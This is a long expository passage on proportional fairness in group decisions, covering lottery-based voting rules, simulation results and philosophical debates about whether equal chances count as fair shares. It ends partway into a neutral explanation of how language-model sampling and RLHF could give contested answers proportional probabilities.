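When voters have more than two grades of preference, they may all rate an outcome highly even though it is nobody's favorite. Suppose ten voters are split into two camps of five. Each camp values its own favorite, x or y, at 1, the other camp's favorite at 0, and a third outcome, c, at 0.8. Random dictatorship never chooses c, because nobody ranks it first. It gives x and y an even chance, so every voter has an expected value of 0.5. Choosing c would give every voter 0.8 for certain.

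The Nash-welfare lottery gives c probability 1. This is optimal if, for each outcome, the sum over voters of their value for that outcome divided by their utility from the lottery is at most 10. For x and y, the sum is 5 · 1/0.8 = 6.25. If voters valued c at v instead, the sum would be 5/v, which is at most 10 whenever v is at least 1/2. So the lottery gives c probability 1 exactly when c is at least as good for everyone as the coin toss.

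When camps differ in size, the larger one is harder to satisfy. If six voters favor x and four favor y, c wins for certain only if the six value c at 0.6 or more. If all ten value c at 0.55, the lottery gives x a probability of 1/9 and c a probability of 8/9. The six then get an expected value of exactly 0.6, and the four get 0.49, more than the 0.4 they would get from random dictatorship.

### Overstating one's attachment

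These figures assume honest ratings. In the example with two equal camps, suppose the supporters of x claim to value c at only 0.25. The lottery then gives x a probability of 1/3 and c a probability of 2/3. Their true expected utility rises from 0.8 to 0.87, and the other camp's falls to 0.53. But if both camps report 0.25, c appears worse than a coin toss between their favorites, so the lottery becomes that coin toss and everyone's expected utility falls to 0.5.

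Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) conjecture in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* that the camps can still settle on the compromise, with each camp rating it at that camp's fraction of the electorate, here 1/2. The compromise then ties with the coin toss, and the paper's tie-breaking rule selects the compromise. If either camp rated the compromise any lower, the group would get the coin toss instead, and that camp would be worse off.

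In *Efficient compromising*, Börgers and Postl (2009) study two people who rank three outcomes in opposite orders. The middle outcome is the compromise, and only each person knows how much they value it. They find that no rule can both get the two people to reveal these values truthfully and pick the compromise whenever its weighted total utility is higher than that of either person's favorite.

### Consensus, or else a random ballot

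A group can avoid ratings by asking each voter only whether they accept the compromise. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, propose the following procedure:

1. Each voter secretly fills in two ballots, naming an outcome to accept as a consensus on one and their favorite on the other.
2. If all the consensus ballots name the same outcome, it wins.
3. Otherwise the group draws one of the other ballots at random, and the favorite named on it wins.

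In their example, six members of a group of ten prefer the status quo, four prefer a motion to change it, and all ten like an amended motion almost as much as their favorite. If the group keeps the status quo or takes a majority vote when consensus fails, the six can get their favorite by refusing the amended motion. If the fallback is a random ballot, refusing gives them only a 60 percent chance of getting it. Suppose everyone values their favorite at 1, the amended motion at 0.8, and the remaining option at 0. The random ballot is then worth 0.6 on average to each of the six and 0.4 to each of the four, so all ten should accept the amended motion.

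The threat weakens as the majority grows. A camp of nine expects 0.9 from the lottery and would refuse a compromise worth 0.8.

Heitzig had asked an email list on voting methods in 2007 which rule would elect the compromise even if voters acted strategically. As Heitzig and Simmons (2020) recall in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, it soon seemed obvious that no rule without chance would do. (The 2024 paper mentions a partial exception. Under Borda scores, a camp needs about two thirds of the voters to force its favorite through.)

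As under random dictatorship, voters can safely name their true favorite on the second ballot. On the consensus ballot, however, if two voters refuse c, no single voter can secure it by changing their ballot, so a group can get stuck with the lottery even though everyone would prefer c. Heitzig and Simmons therefore assume that voters can talk and coordinate. They prove that if some outcome is at least as good as the lottery for everyone and better for someone, the lottery is no longer stable, because the whole group would gain by switching to that outcome. The only plans that no set of voters would want to abandon are those that always end in a consensus nobody considers worse than the lottery.

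That proof also assumes that voters know each other's preferences. *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules* (Börgers and Smith, 2014) drops this assumption for a nearly identical rule. It shows that, whatever voters believe about each other, each can expect at least as much as under random dictatorship. But a voter whose beliefs are wrong may end up worse off. Suppose one of five voters favors x, thinks the other four favor y, and accepts a compromise worth 0.4 instead of a supposed 1/5 chance of x. If three of the others also favor x, random dictatorship would have been worth 0.8 to this voter. Börgers and Smith prove that every alternative to random dictatorship sometimes leaves someone worse off in this way, given everyone's actual preferences.

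### One holdout

A unanimity requirement gives every voter a veto. If each voter independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing, out of spite or by mistake, ten voters reach consensus 90 percent of the time, a hundred voters 37 percent of the time, and a thousand voters almost never.

If 90 percent of the voters could decide the outcome, nine people in a group of ten could take away the tenth person's share of the probability. Heitzig and Simmons suggest letting voters set their own thresholds. Each voter lists the compromises they would accept, marks the one they prefer, and states what fraction of the electorate must join in. The rule finds the largest set of voters whose conditions are all met, then draws one ballot from the whole electorate. If that ballot belongs to someone in the set, that person's preferred compromise wins. Otherwise, the drawn voter's favorite wins.

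In an example with ten voters, nine accept either of two compromises if 90 percent of the electorate joins. Six of the nine prefer one compromise and three prefer the other, so the two have 60 and 30 percent chances of being chosen. The tenth voter holds out and keeps a 10 percent chance for their own favorite, but can no longer force the fallback lottery on the other nine.

### Support that depends on other people's support

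The maximal partial consensus rule, or MaxParC, applies conditions of this kind to each outcome separately. Heitzig and colleagues designed it to repair a weakness of the conditional utilitarian rule, which gives each voter's share to the most popular outcome they approve. Suppose all ten voters in the two-camp example approve their favorite and c, so c receives all ten shares and wins. If one supporter of y then withdraws approval from c, that voter's share goes to y and the other nine still go to c, which raises the voter's utility from 0.8 to 0.82. Every voter has the same incentive, but if they all withdraw approval from c, their utility returns to 0.5.

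Under MaxParC, each voter rates every outcome from 0 to 100. A voter who rates an outcome r approves it if fewer than r percent of all voters don't approve it. A voter therefore always approves an outcome they rate 100 and never approves one they rate 0.

These conditions depend on each other, but they are easy to solve. The group sorts the voters by their rating of c, from lowest to highest, and finds the first one whose rating exceeds the percentage of voters before them. That voter and everyone after them approve c. With ratings of 0, 5, 25, 30, 40, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 100, the first such voter is the third, whose rating of 25 exceeds the 20% of voters before them, so eight voters approve c. The group repeats this for every outcome, then applies the conditional utilitarian rule to the approvals.

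The table shows what happens to the two camps if everyone gives their own favorite 100 and the rival's favorite 0.

| Ratings of c | Voters who approve c | Mixture | Utility, x camp | Utility, y camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give 10 | 10 | c 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One supporter of y gives 0, the rest 10 | 0 | x 50%, y 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One supporter of y gives 0, the rest 20 | 9 | c 90%, y 10% | 0.72 | 0.82 |

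With ten voters, rating the compromise c at 10 means supporting it only if everyone else does. This removes the temptation to withdraw, since a voter who withdraws drops from 0.8 to 0.5, but it also lets a single holdout block the compromise. A rating of 20 limits the damage from a holdout who really dislikes c, but it rewards one who only pretends to, so voters have to guess which kind they face.

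MaxParC also supports compromises that only part of the group likes. Suppose four voters favor x, three favor y and three favor z. The supporters of x and y value c at 0.8, and the supporters of z value it at 0. The seven who like c rate it at 40, which means they approve it if fewer than 40 percent of voters don't. Only 30 percent don't, so c gets 70 percent and z gets 30 percent. Each of the seven then expects 0.56, compared with 0.4 or 0.3 under random dictatorship, and the supporters of z still expect 0.3. If one of the seven withdrew, 40 percent would not approve c, so the other six would no longer approve it either.

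Heitzig and colleagues prove that, for three camps like these, there are ratings that no camp or alliance of camps would gain by changing. These ratings give the compromise either all the probability or the combined share of the camps that like it. The proof requires the compromise to be attractive enough, and it doesn't show that voters will find these ratings. Small ratings are also risky. If sixty voters favor x and the other forty rate it 1, thinking this means almost no support, all hundred end up approving x, and it wins for certain.

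### Simulations and an experiment

Heitzig and Simmons first tested how often good compromises exist. They placed 10 to 1,000 voters and 3 to 24 outcomes at random positions in a space where voters prefer nearby outcomes, and ran 1,000 trials for each setting. In each trial, everyone who preferred the most widely acceptable compromise to random dictatorship gave it their share of the probability, and the rest gave theirs to their favorites. With three outcomes, 58 to 77 percent of voters joined the compromise on average, depending on the setting, and the group achieved 16 to 44 percent of the largest possible gain in total utility over random dictatorship. With 24 outcomes, 78 to 100 percent joined and the gain was 56 to 99 percent of the maximum. The simulation assumed that these voters would cooperate, so the results show only what compromise could achieve if they did.

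The 2024 study also modeled how people vote in almost three million decision problems, with different numbers of voters and outcomes, several models of preferences and different attitudes to risk. Simulated voters answered opinion polls, then voted, and in some runs could keep changing their ballots. Some voted honestly or lazily, while others used rules of thumb, trial and error or coordinated strategies. The table gives average satisfaction, from 0 percent for a voter's least preferred outcome to 100 percent for their favorite.

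| Rules | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Plurality, approval, range and instant-runoff voting | 67% |
| Nash-welfare lottery, MaxParC and a rule based on two-way majority votes | 61% |
| Random dictatorship and two versions of consensus with a random-ballot fallback | 57% |

The consensus rules did no better than random dictatorship, which suggests that the simulated voters seldom reached unanimity. MaxParC was less random than the Nash-welfare lottery. Its most likely outcome had an average probability of 69 percent, and it chose an outcome with certainty in 19 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent and 11 percent for the Nash-welfare lottery.

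Heitzig and colleagues argue that the utility lost to fairness is small compared with the inequality that majority rule creates. Under range voting, which picks the outcome with the highest total rating, the gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter was usually large. In more than 75 percent of the problems, this gap was at least seven times the average utility lost by using MaxParC instead. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap MaxParC closes. Any rule that selects a single outcome, even by lottery, can leave someone with their least preferred one.

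They also ran an online experiment with 616 people, who voted in groups of five on how to divide money. Computer players filled empty places in about half of the rounds. After eight rounds of plurality voting and eight of MaxParC, 32 percent chose MaxParC for the last two rounds, although they had calculated that 44.8 percent would do so if everyone were rational and self-interested. People were more likely to choose plurality voting if they had been placed in the majority more often or if they found MaxParC difficult. Average earnings were almost the same, at 36.3 points under plurality voting and 35.5 under MaxParC.

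### A lottery that never takes place

Under all these rules, the group draws a ballot if compromise fails. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, uses only the threat of a lottery. Someone unsure which moral theory is correct imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability of being right. The delegates bargain and vote in the belief that each action's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but the action with the most votes always wins.

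The imagined lottery gives a majority a reason to make concessions, and the actual rule avoids the drawbacks of acting at random. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) uses the term "proportional chances voting" for the system the delegates believe is in use. In its example, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. The other 60 strongly oppose pork, and 10 of them oppose clams just as strongly. Nobody strongly opposes the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to agree on it.

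The trick works only because the delegates are imaginary. As Newberry and Ord note, real members of parliament would see that the largest bloc always wins, and the majority would then have no reason to compromise.

It also protects a minority only when there is something to bargain over. If 60 delegates want one action, 40 want another and no compromise exists, the 60 always win, as they would under majority rule. Delegates who wrongly expect a lottery can also vote badly. Suppose 30 want an action that the other 70 consider terrible, while the 70 divide evenly among seven actions they find almost equally good. Because they expect a lottery, the 70 see little reason to unite behind one of the seven. The terrible action then wins for certain with 30 votes, whereas a real lottery would have given it only a 30 percent chance. Grouping similar actions before the vote would prevent this, but someone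 would have to decide which ones count as similar.

Letting the delegates bargain over many decisions at once creates more room for compromise, because each delegate can give way on decisions that matter little to its theory and insist on those that matter a lot. Newberry and Ord concede that bargaining over all of a person's decisions at once would be too complex to give much practical guidance.

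## Whether a chance counts as a share

On the clinic committee, average fair share gives site a, which voters 3 and 4 both like, a probability of 2/5. But if they lose the draw, they don't get two fifths of a clinic. Philosophers have argued about what such a chance is worth, mostly using other examples, such as two patients who need the same kidney.

### The argument for equal chances

The case for treating chances as shares has three premises.

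1. Each member has a claim on the group's decision.
2. The group should satisfy equal claims equally.
3. If the group can satisfy only one claim, giving every claimant an equal chance comes closest to satisfying them equally.

A group should therefore give each member the same chance of deciding, as random dictatorship does. Proportional shares for groups then follow without any premise about groups.

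Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains a claim, in the narrow sense used here, as a duty owed to a particular person, as opposed to a general reason to do good. Someone who needs an onion may have a claim on a neighbor they have often helped, but not on strangers. In a vote, members have claims because they belong to the group, and giving each one ballot treats their claims as equal, even though they may not be. For example, a committee member who can't drive has more at stake in where a clinic is built than one who lives halfway between two possible sites. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, points out that a group can give such people extra votes, and that a random draw then automatically gives them larger chances.

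Most of the dispute is about whether an equal chance really is a near substitute for equal satisfaction.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism from a few axioms. If individuals and society both rank lotteries by expected utility, and society favors whatever raises individuals' expected utilities, then society must maximize a weighted sum of those utilities.

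Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with a case of one indivisible good and two people, A and B, who have equal claims to it. Let W be the value to society if A gets the good. Since the claims are equal, W is also the value if B gets it. A coin toss between them then has the value

½W + ½W = W,

so society should be indifferent between tossing the coin and simply handing the good to A. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives B "a fair shake".

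The two methods differ ex ante, because giving the good to A outright gives A a chance of 1 and B a chance of 0, while the coin gives each a chance of 1/2. They look the same ex post, since either way one person has the good and the other has nothing. Harsanyi judged the methods by their results and accepted the indifference between them, while Diamond judged them by the chances they gave each person.

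Neither standard seems enough alone. Suppose a town is deciding whether to fund wells for two villages. It could toss a coin to choose between funding both wells and funding neither, or to choose which village gets a single well. Each village has a 1/2 chance of a well either way, but only the first toss guarantees that the villages end up equal.

Judging by chances alone also leads to an odd result after the coin toss. Suppose A wins. Giving A the good now leaves B with no chance, whereas another toss would give B a chance of 1/2. Someone who cared only about present chances would therefore toss again after every result. To justify stopping, they would have to say that B's earlier chance still counts. Since B no longer has that chance, it must matter as part of how the group treated B.

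### Broome's account of fairness

The philosopher John Broome developed the best-known theory along these lines in two papers, from 1984 and 1990. In this theory, fairness requires that people's claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength. It is purely comparative. If two people have equal claims and both get nothing, Broome considers them perfectly fairly treated. A separate requirement, which isn't part of fairness, is that claims should be satisfied at all. A lottery falls between the other options:

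| | Equal chances | Equal results | Someone benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the good | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hold a lottery | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give the good to A | No | No | Yes |

A lottery is therefore never completely fair. For the clinic committee, perfect fairness would mean having no clinic. A group should hold a lottery only if the benefit outweighs the unfairness of the result, and Piller notes that sometimes it doesn't. Two children may each prefer no Sunday outing to one that the other chose, and two rival firms may prefer that neither gets a public resource.

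Many people find it strange to call helping nobody the fairest option. Brad Hooker asks whether someone who owes money to two people treats them fairly by burning the money. Piller answers that this is unjust but not unfair, and that we need a purely comparative word in our moral vocabulary. Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases*, prefers to define fairness as equal consideration of everyone's claims, which includes a reason to help somebody. On that definition, the lottery is the fairest option.

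Broome wrote that a lottery gives each claimant "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", which readers have understood in two ways. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, two legal scholars, had argued in 1988 that a lottery divides an indivisible good into equal probabilities, so that everyone gets a portion. Many readers attribute the same view to Broome. Piller objects that this is a division in name only. Cutting a cake in half leaves nothing over, but after two people split the chances of getting a kidney, the kidney is still there and one of them gets all of it. On Piller's reading, Broome meant that a lottery partly satisfies the demand for fairness, not anyone's claim to the good.

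Hooker's other objection concerns claims of different strength. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save their life, another needs it to save a little finger, and a life is worth a thousand fingers. Satisfying claims in proportion to their strength seems to require a lottery in which the person who would lose a finger wins about once in a thousand draws. Hooker thinks it completely fair to give the medicine to the person who would die. Piller replies that Broome's theory can allow this, because a weighted lottery is fair in its chances but may be very unfair in its result. If the strengths of the claims are 51 to 49, denying the weaker claim any chance is the greater unfairness, but at 90 to 10 the risk that the weaker claim wins may be worse.

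This objection doesn't carry over directly to minorities in a vote. If forty voters out of a hundred prefer one outcome and sixty prefer another, the forty's favorite has less support, but each of them has as strong a claim as anyone else. The objection does apply when one side stands to lose more than the other, a difference that approval ballots don't record.

### What the loser received

Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?* (2015), doubts that anyone is morally required to hold a lottery between two people with equal claims, and argues that a chance is not a benefit in its own right. Suppose a rescuer can save only you or A, and will either toss a fair coin or save the person whose name they have already written on a slip of paper. You consider both names equally likely. Each method offers you a 50 percent prospect of survival. If you preferred the coin because it also gives you a chance,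 you would be counting the same 50 percent twice. You might then prefer the coin even if you thought the slip slightly more likely to have your name on it.

In another of Henning's examples, several hungry people need a single can of food. If the organizers first hand out can openers and then decide who gets the can, everyone has good reason to want an opener. But those who get only an opener are no better off than if the winner had received the can and an opener together. Henning suspects that chances are similar, since they are useful only as a means of getting the good.

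How you would value a chance after losing the draw supports this. If you lost a coin toss for your life and the authorities offered to cancel it and hold a new lottery with worse odds, you would accept any new chance, however small. You wouldn't feel that you were giving up something valuable by canceling the old one.

Piller replies that these arguments refute Kornhauser and Sager but not Broome, whose view doesn't depend on chances being benefits. On Piller's reading, Broome thinks an equal chance matters because it is one relevant way of treating people equally. This seems right as a reading of Broome, but it doesn't explain why fairness would require equal chances when nobody thinks it requires an equal distribution of can openers. The reason may be that chances connect a person's claim to the decision. After a draw, a group can tell the forty who lost that any of their ballots could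 have decided the result, which it can't tell them after a majority vote with sixty on the other side.

Another defense of lotteries is that they keep bad reasons, such as racism, out of a decision. Henning accepts the aim but denies that it requires equal chances. A rescuer who doesn't know the two people's birthdays could roll a 365-sided die and save the person whose birthday comes next after the day it shows. If A's birthday is a week before B's, A has a 98 percent chance, but prejudice plays no part in the choice. Henning concludes that a rescuer may also simply pick someone.

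That conclusion doesn't help a group that votes. A rescuer in a lifeboat is a third party, but committee members decide among their own claims. If sixty of them "simply pick" x, they pick their own favorite. Their situation is closer to another of Henning's examples, in which two people both want the car for the afternoon and neither will give way. If the two agree to toss a coin, the agreement changes what each is entitled to, and the loser can no longer object. But this justification depends on actual consent, and a majority that always wins has little reason to give it.

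The kind of chance people get also matters. *Let them Eat Chances* (Wasserman 1996) begins with the American draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970, which people challenged because the lots seemed poorly mixed and the birth dates came out in clusters. Nobody suspected that anyone had intended this or knew whom it would favor. If lotteries are fair because they exclude bad motives, nothing went wrong, but if they are fair because the probabilities are equal, some men had a complaint they could not have known about beforehand. Henning also credits Wasserman with the point that a lottery can assure everyone involved that no bad reasons influenced the decision, which requires a draw that people can check.

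### Saving the larger group

The hardest test of proportional chances is a choice between lives. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagined a supply of medicine that could save either one person, David, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Taurek denied that five deaths are worse than one from any neutral point of view, since nobody suffers more than one death. He would toss a coin. Henning shows that Taurek didn't present the coin toss as a duty, though later writers often do. Taurek thought that a rescuer who knew and liked David could save him without tossing a coin.

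In 2004 Jens Timmermann proposed an "individualist lottery" instead. The rescuer draws one of the six names, each with probability 1/6, and saves that person. If it is one of the five, the rescuer can save the other four as well without taking anything further from David. The five therefore have a 5/6 chance of being saved, although the rescuer never compares the sizes of the groups. This is random dictatorship, where each person's favorite outcome is the one in which they live.

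The three usual answers correspond to rules for fair mixing. Taurek's coin flip matches the egalitarian rule, the weighted lottery matches random dictatorship and the Nash-welfare lottery, and saving the five matches the utilitarian rule.

| | David's chance | Chance of each of the five | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4⅓ |
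| Save the larger group | 0 | 1 | 5 |

T. M. Scanlon objected to tossing a coin in 1998 on behalf of the additional people. Suppose a rescuer is about to toss a coin to decide whether to save A or B, then notices C next to B. If the rescuer tosses the coin anyway, C's presence makes no difference. The egalitarian rule has the same defect, because a voter who copies an existing ballot has no effect. Scanlon concluded that the rescuer should save the larger group, but Saunders points out that this policy also ignores people. The table shows the chance that the rescuer saves the first group.

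| Group sizes | Coin | Weighted lottery | Save the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 against 1 | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 3 against 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 against 2 | 50% | 60% | 100% |

Only under the weighted lottery does every additional person change the chances.

Scanlon's own objection to weighted lotteries was that there is no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck". Saunders takes this to mean that chance has already decided who is in which group. Suppose five people are on a sinking ship, and luck puts four in a lifeboat and leaves one in the water. If the rescuers always save the larger group, everyone on board had an 80 percent chance of rescue. With a weighted lottery, the figure would have been

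0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68.

Before the ship sank, all five would have preferred the policy of saving the larger group. In *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, Bradley uses a similar case, in which the Joker randomly divides three hostages into a pair and a single hostage, and Batman, who believes in tossing coins, can free only one group. Tossing a coin gives each hostage a 1/2 chance of being freed, while always freeing the pair gives each a 2/3 chance.

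But chance doesn't always decide who is in which group. Saunders imagines that David is a fisherman who always goes out alone, while the others are vacationers who always sail together. David never had a chance of being in the larger group, so the argument from the ship gives him no reason to accept the policy. Saunders adds that David might still accept it as a general rule for all kinds of emergencies, since he could be one of many people in a burning building.

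### Who wins and who loses

Iwao Hirose raised two objections to weighted lotteries in 2007. Suppose a rescuer can save either A alone or B and C together. Each person has a 1/3 chance of being drawn, but B and C each have a 2/3 chance of being saved because each also benefits if the other is drawn, so the chances are unequal. If they may not benefit in this way, a third of the total chance is wasted, and the best equal arrangement is a coin toss. Hirose's second objection is that the rescuer could just as well draw the person who will not be saved. If drawing B means abandoning C too, A survives with probability 2/3, and the smaller group has the larger chance.

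Saunders answers both objections by drawing the losers one at a time. If the first loser is A, the conflict is over and the rescuer saves B and C. If the first loser is B, a second draw decides between A and C. The probabilities are then 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and C together, and 1/6 each for B alone and C alone. When the lottery selects B or C alone, the rescuer can save the other member of the pair too without reducing A's chance, so the chances are again 1/3 for A and 2/3 for the pair.

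Saunders leaves open whether this method always gives proportional chances, but it does with two groups. Suppose the rescuer keeps drawing losers, even after one group is gone, until only one name is left. The last person belongs to the group that survives longest, and everyone is equally likely to be last. So a group of k out of n people wins with probability k/n, just as it would if the rescuer drew a single winner.

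The simplest reply to all these lotteries is that the rescuer should save the five. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that the coin toss is the only fair procedure but that saving five people does enough good to override fairness. Hirose points out that a weighted lottery could save one person and let a million die. Adams, in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* (2020), argues that even the most plausible version of the weighted lottery fails to show every individual equal moral respect.

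How much good a lottery gives up is easy to calculate for two camps. If the larger one is a fraction s of the group, choosing its favorite satisfies s of the members. The proportional lottery satisfies s² + (1 − s)² on average, so the loss is

s − s² − (1 − s)² = (2s − 1)(1 − s).

Compared with always saving the larger group, proportional chances lose the most lives on average when the larger group's share, s, is 3/4. The expected loss is then 1/8 of everyone at risk. For David and the five, it is 1/9 of the six people, or two thirds of a life.

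An expected loss of two thirds of a life is a strong reason to save the five without a lottery, while losing the same fraction of a group's satisfaction with where to eat lunch is only a weak reason to avoid one. But lower stakes also weaken the loser's complaint, so low stakes alone don't justify a lottery to someone who would save the five. A better reason to treat votes differently from rescues is that the same people may lose repeatedly.

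### Lottery voting

*Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar 1984) is mainly about permanent minorities. Under lottery voting, citizens would vote in local districts as they do now, but each district would elect its representative by random dictatorship. Amar's main examples of people shut out by majority rule are poor and Black Americans. Courts can protect such minorities, but judges must then decide which groups deserve protection, and integration can erode a group's own culture. Lottery voting doesn't require a list of protected groups, and it would also help people with unpopular opinions, such as libertarians and socialists.

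Amar compares the proposal to changes in how American juries were selected. Local officials once handpicked jurors of good reputation, which left out many women, poor people and nonwhite people. In 1975 the Supreme Court endorsed the idea that a jury should represent a cross section of the community, and many jurisdictions moved to random selection.

Random ballots suit a legislature because it fills many seats at once. Suppose a party has 40 percent of the vote in each of 435 districts and a single rival has the rest. Under ordinary voting, the party wins no seats. Under lottery voting, it wins 174 on average, give or take about 10. Amar (1995), in *Lottery Voting*, accepts that a single district may elect an odd winner and relies on the law of averages to make the whole body representative.

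The same arithmetic shows how serious the objection about extreme winners is. A fringe party with 1 percent support in every district would almost certainly win at least one of the 435 seats, but would average only four or five. If the country chose a president this way, the party would have a 1 percent chance of winning the whole office. A minimum number of votes could exclude such candidates, but it would also exclude small minorities with reasonable aims. Saunders argues in the 2010 article that if a society should exclude a group like the Ku Klux Klan, it should do so because the group's policies are unjust, not because it is small. A society that agrees has to decide which outcomes are unacceptable before anyone draws a ballot.

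Amar considers lottery voting workable only for choosing representatives, who then make the actual decisions. If they decide by majority vote, a party with 40 percent of the seats can still lose every time, although it has gained a voice and something to bargain with. Saunders goes further and suggests that groups could decide issues directly by drawing a ballot. The argument rests on separating three ideas:

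- **Democracy** means that a group's decisions respond to its members' expressed wishes.
- **Political equality** means that every member has an equal influence, or an equal chance of influence.
- **Majority rule** means that the option with the most votes wins.

Lottery voting meets the first two conditions but not the third. All voters have the same chance of deciding, although supporters of a popular option are more likely to get their way. Saunders claims only that majority rule needs an argument of its own, not that lottery voting is better in general.

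Amar notes that majority rule guarantees more winners than losers on every issue. With sixty voters against forty, a random ballot leaves most people disappointed 40 percent of the time. Those people may also refuse to accept the result as legitimate, particularly if it is a law that the state enforces against them.

Majority rule is also better for everyone than lottery voting if alliances shift. Suppose a 60 to 40 split recurs on many issues, but people change sides at random from one issue to the next. Each person then wins 60 percent of the time under majority rule but only 52 percent under lottery voting, by the same calculation as for the sinking ship. If the same forty people are always in the minority, however, they never win under majority rule but have a 40 percent chance under the lottery.

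If the voters disagree about a fact, the case for a majority vote is stronger still. Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem applies when voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 such voters are each right with probability 0.6, a randomly drawn ballot is right 60 percent of the time and the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. Proportional chances make sense when voters have competing interests or values, but not when they are trying to establish a fact, such as whether a bridge is safe.

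Deciding by lottery can also make policy unstable. If sixty voters want one policy and forty want another, two independent draws give different results 48 percent of the time, even though nobody has changed their mind. A pension system could hardly work under such reversals. The losing side would also have a reason to demand another draw immediately, whereas a second majority vote among the same voters would change nothing. Henning observes that a lottery gives people their promised chance only if everyone treats the result as binding, so the group needs a rule about how soon it may vote again.

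### One draw and many

The worry that a loser ends up with nothing is strongest when there is only one draw. Over many draws, a group's share of wins tends to approach its chance of winning each one. The table shows what happens to a 20 percent minority if the whole group draws a ballot independently each time.

| Number of draws | Expected wins | Chance of no wins | Typical deviation from a 20% share |
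|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 40 points |
| 10 | 2 | 10.7% | 13 points |
| 20 | 4 | 1.2% | 9 points |
| 100 | 20 | about 1 in 5 billion | 4 points |

The probability that the minority wins nothing in ten draws is 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107. After a hundred draws, its share is 20 percent, give or take 4 points, and we can explain what it received without a theory of surrogate satisfaction. A hundred draws would take about two years for a club that draws a ballot every week, but four centuries for a country that elects a president every four years.

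The table also assumes that all the decisions matter equally. If one of them matters more than the rest together, a hundred draws offer little more protection than one. For example, a minority that gets its choice of lunch twenty times but loses the vote on moving the office has received less than a fifth of what was at stake.

Philosophers disagree about whether to judge each lottery separately. Le Blevennec's *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (2023) reports that Gerard Vong criticizes Broome's account as unfair in cases that extend over time, and argues that a fair lottery in such cases must be spread over time too. If the draws are independent, a minority that has lost nine times in a row still has only a 20 percent chance in the tenth. That is hard to defend to its members if the whole group could have planned all ten decisions together.

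A smaller case from Hirose, which Saunders develops in the 2009 article, shows the difference. Two hungry people need bread, and there are two loaves. One coin toss for both loaves gives each person an equal chance but leaves one of them with nothing. A separate toss for each loaf produces an even division half the time. If the organizer draws one name for the first loaf and doesn't put it back in the hat, each person is sure to get a loaf. All three methods are equally fair ex ante, but each is fairer ex post than the one before.

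### Rotation

A fixed rotation applies the same idea to decisions. If the minority of 20 percent chooses every fifth time, it is guaranteed exactly two decisions in ten. Henning describes a way to combine this with equal chances. Suppose an institution must repeatedly choose between a man and a woman with equal claims. It can alternate between men and women, and toss a coin once to decide which comes first. Everybody then has a 1/2 chance before the toss, and the totals are sure to be balanced. For the 20 percent minority, the group could randomly draw one of five starting positions in the rotation. Before the draw, the minority would have a 1/5 chance of winning each decision, and it would win exactly one of any five consecutive decisions.

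Henning then argues that the coin is unnecessary, because an official who prefers men gains nothing by choosing which sequence to use. A quota that lets officials pick freely, as long as they meet the required totals, would do as well. This is convincing if there will be many similar decisions, but less so if the first decision is more important than the later ones or the group may break up before the minority's turn. A random starting position at least gives the minority its proportional chance of getting the decision that matters.

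Rotation is impossible for a single decision, so a lottery is the only way to give a minority a proportional part in it. A lottery also has an advantage in some recurring decisions. Under rotation, everyone knows in advance whose turn is next, so whoever controls the agenda can save trivial questions for the minority and important ones for the majority. A lottery prevents this if the group chooses the question before drawing the ballot.

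Rotation among groups also requires someone to decide what the groups are and how large each one is. On the clinic committee, voter 5 sides with voter 3 about site b and with voters 1 and 2 about site d, so it isn't clear whose turn would count as voter 5's. People also change their minds, and new members join. A random ballot adjusts to all of this because it uses only the ballots cast on the current question.

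Rotating among individuals avoids most of these difficulties. Ten people can put their names in a hat and draw one for each decision without returning it, and the person drawn decides according to their current opinion. If two of the ten belong to a minority, the minority decides exactly twice in ten rounds. But the draws become more predictable as the hat empties. Before the tenth decision, everyone knows whose name is left and can arrange the agenda accordingly. Returning each name to the hat prevents this, but restores the 10.7 percent risk that the minority never decides in ten rounds.

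## Ways to randomize an AI model's behavior in proportion to its public

A language model already chooses its responses at random, so it doesn't need a separate draw like a club that decides by random ballot. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and picking one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For any prompt, the model's policy is therefore a mixture whose outcomes are the possible responses. If 60 percent of the public want one answer to a contested question and 40 percent want another, training can give the two groups proportional chances by setting the probabilities of those answers to 60 and 40 percent.

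### How preference training sets the proportions

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person chooses the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. It usually gives each response a score r such that people prefer x to y with probability e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)), a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model.
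3. An algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average score.

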